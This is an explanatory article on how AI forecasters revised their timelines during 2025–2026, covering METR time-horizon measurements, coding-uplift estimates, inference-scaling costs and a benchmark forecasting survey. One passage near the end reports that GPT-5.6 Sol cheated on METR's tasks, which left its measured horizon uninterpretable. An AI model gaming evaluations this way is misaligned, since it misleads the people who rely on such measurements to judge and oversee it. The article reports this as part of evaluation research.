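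The theoretical argument is reasonable. If AI will someday beat people at tasks of every length, the curve must bend upward at some point. But this doesn't show that the bend will come in the next few years, and a few years of data can't settle whether it will.

### Where the five years came from

The headline milestone in April 2025 had been a Superhuman Coder. This is a stronger system than an Automated Coder: it matches a project whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times faster and are 30 times as numerous. With Lifland's parameters at their medians, the simpler version of the old model gave January 2027 for this milestone and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

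- About two years came from a weaker speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns: it assumed that doubling research effort forever would double the rate of progress forever, although ideas get harder to find. It also credited half-capable systems with too much help, partly because of a bug.
- About one year came from new parameter estimates, mostly for how the time horizon grows.
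- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from treating the computing power used for experiments as a separate input. The old model had counted only labor, as if extra researchers never had to wait for chips.

Only 0.6 of the five years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected. Most of the revision therefore reflects problems in the old model rather than AI progress in 2025, and it would have been just as justified in April 2025 had the authors noticed those problems then.

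The size of the revision depends on the assumed growth curve. With exponential growth, the old model gives September 2028, and the revision shrinks to three and a quarter years.

Lifland hadn't fully believed the old model. In April 2025, his own median for a Superhuman Coder was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He made a similar adjustment in December, moving his forecast for an Automated Coder from the new model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown errors and partly because good training data might run short. He gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of its arriving after 2085.

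Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He felt that coding automation had to be less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He also thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because labs couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as fast as they had since 2024.

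### Shorter again by April

No slowdown had appeared by spring. Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first reassessment of 2026 in February. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

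If events unfolded at 65% of the scenario's speed, the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Second Thoughts pointed out that benchmark scores and data center construction had raised the 65% average, while AI's speed-up of software research, which matters most for the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. The AI 2027 side replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't address the point about research. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had increased the overall figure to about 75%.

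In April Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes these changes mainly to METR's new version of its time horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and to the latest models staying on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

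Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one, based on judgment rather than measurement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together, the shorter horizon and faster doublings bring the simple exponential date forward by a little over two years. By the count above, about three quarters of that comes from the faster doublings.

### Measuring the speed-up instead

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had accepted part of the critics' case. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needed, and that disagreement over the curve could lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two other ways to forecast a date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

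Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, which has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

This method is less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but the starting value is hard to estimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. A starting value of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

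The full model's three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the authors might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views. The new median forecasts for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for their colleague Brendan Halstead.

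The authors defined these forecasts slightly differently from the earlier ones. Until August they hadn't settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Since then they have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible, which would make some dates earlier even if their views about the technology hadn't changed.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

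The largest revision came less than three months later, mainly because of new evidence. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

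Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

On 10 November all the update's authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the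 median was February 2027.

Much depends on METR's estimate, so its weaknesses matter. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. At 1.4, AI's own contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

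Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modeling might contain errors. They couldn't confidently explain why their model had been so wrong about the speed-up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He was puzzled that it had taken a METR report to convince people of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

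## Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and the gap between test scores and usefulness

Google and Anthropic released much stronger models in November 2025, just after many forecasters had lengthened their timelines. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, and Google added it to the AI Mode of its search engine the same day, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Claude Opus 4.5 followed on 24 November.

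*Gemini 3 Pro*, from the research group Epoch AI, ranks Google's model first of the 147 that Epoch was tracking at the time. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, up from 5% for Google's June model. Opus 4.5 fixed 80.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and solved 32 of 39 problems in Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

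The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects. Gemini 3 Pro completed 1% of them, the same as the June model.

### What METR measured

METR estimated time horizons for both models and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released the day after Gemini 3. The table has several rows for some models because METR changed its task set in January 2026 and corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The publication dates come mostly from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the corrected figures.

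| Model | Published | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | 2h 42m (1h 15m – 5h 50m) | 30m (9m – 80m) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 Dec 2025 | 4h 49m (1h 49m – 20h 25m) | 27m |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 29 Jan 2026 | 5h 20m (2h 50m – 12h 9m) | 42m |
| Gemini 3 Pro, new tasks | 3 Feb 2026 | 3h 57m | 43m |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, new tasks | 3 Feb 2026 | 3h 57m | 41m |
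| Claude Opus 4.5, corrected | 3 Mar 2026 | 4.9h (2.7h – 10.4h) | 49m (21m – 105m) |

METR doubted the upper end of its first interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon. It had too few long tasks to rule out a horizon of 20 hours, but after working with the model it would have been surprised if the horizon were that long. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper bound fell to about 12 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

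In November Kokotajlo had said he didn't expect Gemini 3 to bring progress back up to the trend in AI 2027, and by METR's measure he was right. On the new tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's horizon was only 11% longer than the 3 hours 34 minutes GPT-5 had reached in August. Opus 4.5's was about 50% longer. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which would mean a gain of about 70% in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and these releases. The intervals are too wide to conclude that progress had slowed, but neither model was above the trend.

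### Why the 80% horizon lagged

At 80% reliability, Opus 4.5 at first looked no better than GPT-5, which had come out in the summer. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 27 minutes, compared with 26 for GPT-5.

METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, in effect assuming that a model's odds of success on a task of length t are (H/t)^k. Here H is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the two published horizons determine k, which is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.82 for Codex-Max.

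With those values, Opus 4.5 succeeds on about 43% of eight-hour tasks and Codex-Max on 29%. On 15-minute tasks, Opus 4.5 is slightly behind, at 85% compared with 88% for Codex-Max. The two models' curves cross at around 40 minutes, so Codex-Max looks stronger on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones.

A few extra failures on very easy tasks also flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. By the same calculation, Opus 4.5 fails about 3.5% of one-minute tasks and Codex-Max about 1.5%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

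Kokotajlo had noticed that, as a result, a model can get better at one group of tasks, stay the same on all the others, and yet end up with a shorter reported horizon. Something like that may have happened to Opus 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that the model had succeeded on only a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but on about half of those that take 4 to 16. Most of the tasks in the shorter group were about cybersecurity. A curve that falls steadily with task length can't fit that pattern well.

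The choice of statistic affected the AI 2027 authors' forecasts, because their December model used only 80% horizons. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that this ignored Opus 4.5's good result at 50%. The effect was modest. Starting the model's trend at 49 minutes instead of half an hour removes about 0.7 doublings, or four months at the 5.5-month doubling time Kokotajlo was then using.

### Longer thinking and its cost

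Stronger models didn't immediately shorten forecasts, partly because the measurements came late. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5 only eleven days before the AI Futures Project released its model, and didn't publish one for Gemini 3 Pro until February. Forecasters who already expected steady progress also had little reason to change their forecasts in response to a model that was on trend, as METR said Codex-Max was. In the same evaluation, METR warned that agents usually did better on its coding tasks than in messier settings. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

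Wiblin also presented an argument, drawn largely from Toby Ord's work, that the recent pace of progress couldn't last. It concerns inference scaling, which means getting better answers by using more computation each time someone uses a model. More than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models appeared to come from this longer thinking rather than from better reasoning.

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for thinking time at every use. Raising thinking time from nothing to a minute was affordable because the starting point was so low. Raising it from one minute to ten or a hundred for ordinary use would take more chips than exist. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer. If thinking time can't keep growing as it did, much of the progress of 2024 and 2025 was a one-off gain. Labs could put the computation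 into reinforcement learning instead, but that looked expensive too, given Ord's estimate of its efficiency.

One reply is that overall progress had sped up. On Epoch's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, the best available model's score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is good evidence against the popular view that AI had stalled with GPT-5. But it doesn't answer Ord, because a model that thinks for longer gets a higher score whether or not it reasons better. Wiblin himself thought inference scaling had probably caused much of the speed-up.

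A better reply is that prices are falling. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per task to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the same kind of puzzles. A year later it got the same score for $11 per task, about 400 times cheaper. At that rate, an unaffordable amount of thinking soon becomes affordable. But in the 2024 attempt the model wrote encyclopedia-length notes on each puzzle. Costs fall fastest for such extreme attempts, so most uses of AI won't get 400 times cheaper in a year.

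By July Wiblin had partly withdrawn the argument because of an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood looked at METR's tasks and found that an AI's cost of completing one had stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost. Models were writing far longer chains of reasoning, but mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which also take a person longer. (This is one analysis of one benchmark, as Wiblin notes.)

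If the 3% figure is right, labs could spend about 30 times as much on thinking before AI cost as much as a person, but they might not gain much from it. METR gave Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

### Did usefulness lag behind the forecasts?

Patel had said that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. A survey from around the start of 2025 can help test part of this claim. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to forecast five benchmark scores, the revenue of leading AI companies and several other outcomes for the end of the year.

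Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyze the 421 responses. AI Digest had recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. About three quarters claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When surveyed | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
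| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

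The benchmark forecasts were about right on average, with one large miss on Cybench. Some respondents had reasoned that labs wouldn't want to advertise high scores in hacking. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on that benchmark, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterward.

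Revenue was almost twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. It then grew almost fivefold, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct baseline.

Patel's remark holds up well for benchmarks, which rose about as fast as a group with short timelines expected. It holds up poorly for revenue, the only direct measure of commercial value in the survey. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since it also rises when more people pay for a tool that helps each of them a little. But companies seldom spend five times as much on a tool within a year if it doesn't help them.

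The survey is much weaker evidence about whose timelines are right. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch gives Lifland and Erdil as an example.

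Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey and scored her own answers on Planned Obsolescence. She had forecast too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also forecast $17 billion in revenue, far below the actual figure of about $30.5 billion. She noted that forecasters are usually told they make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating real-world use.

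Cotra suspected that the low baseline explained much of her error. Her forecast implied that revenue would grow about 3.8-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $24 billion, which is still too low, but only by about a fifth.

Her median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion. By July, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track to pass $200 billion by the end of the year.

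### How the releases looked later

In July 2026, Wiblin called Opus 4.5 the key breakthrough. In December, tens of thousands of programmers using it through Claude Code reported that they could finally leave an agent to finish a substantial project. Some posted whole games and apps it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The rental price of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July, although newer chips were available.

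Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning that could explain the change. His best explanation was that more data and computation had made mistakes rarer at each step. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. Somewhere in that range, delegating a job becomes quicker than doing it yourself, which could explain why an on-trend model seemed like a sudden advance.

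METR ran into a different problem when it tried to measure the benefit. In early 2025 it had found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up materially, but that the trial could no longer show by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it unaided. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was a poor measure of their speed. Both problems suggest that developers had come to rely on the tools, and the first probably caused the trial to understate the speed-up.

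Time horizons kept growing. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could measure. Cheating then made the results harder to interpret. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure reliable.

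In February, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that the growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computation. On 20 November METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

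AI also got better at messy work, but from a much lower level. Gemini 3 Pro had completed 1% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, and the best score is now 41%. In July Wiblin described a café in Stockholm that an AI manages. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. He considered this kind of weakness the main evidence for longer timelines.
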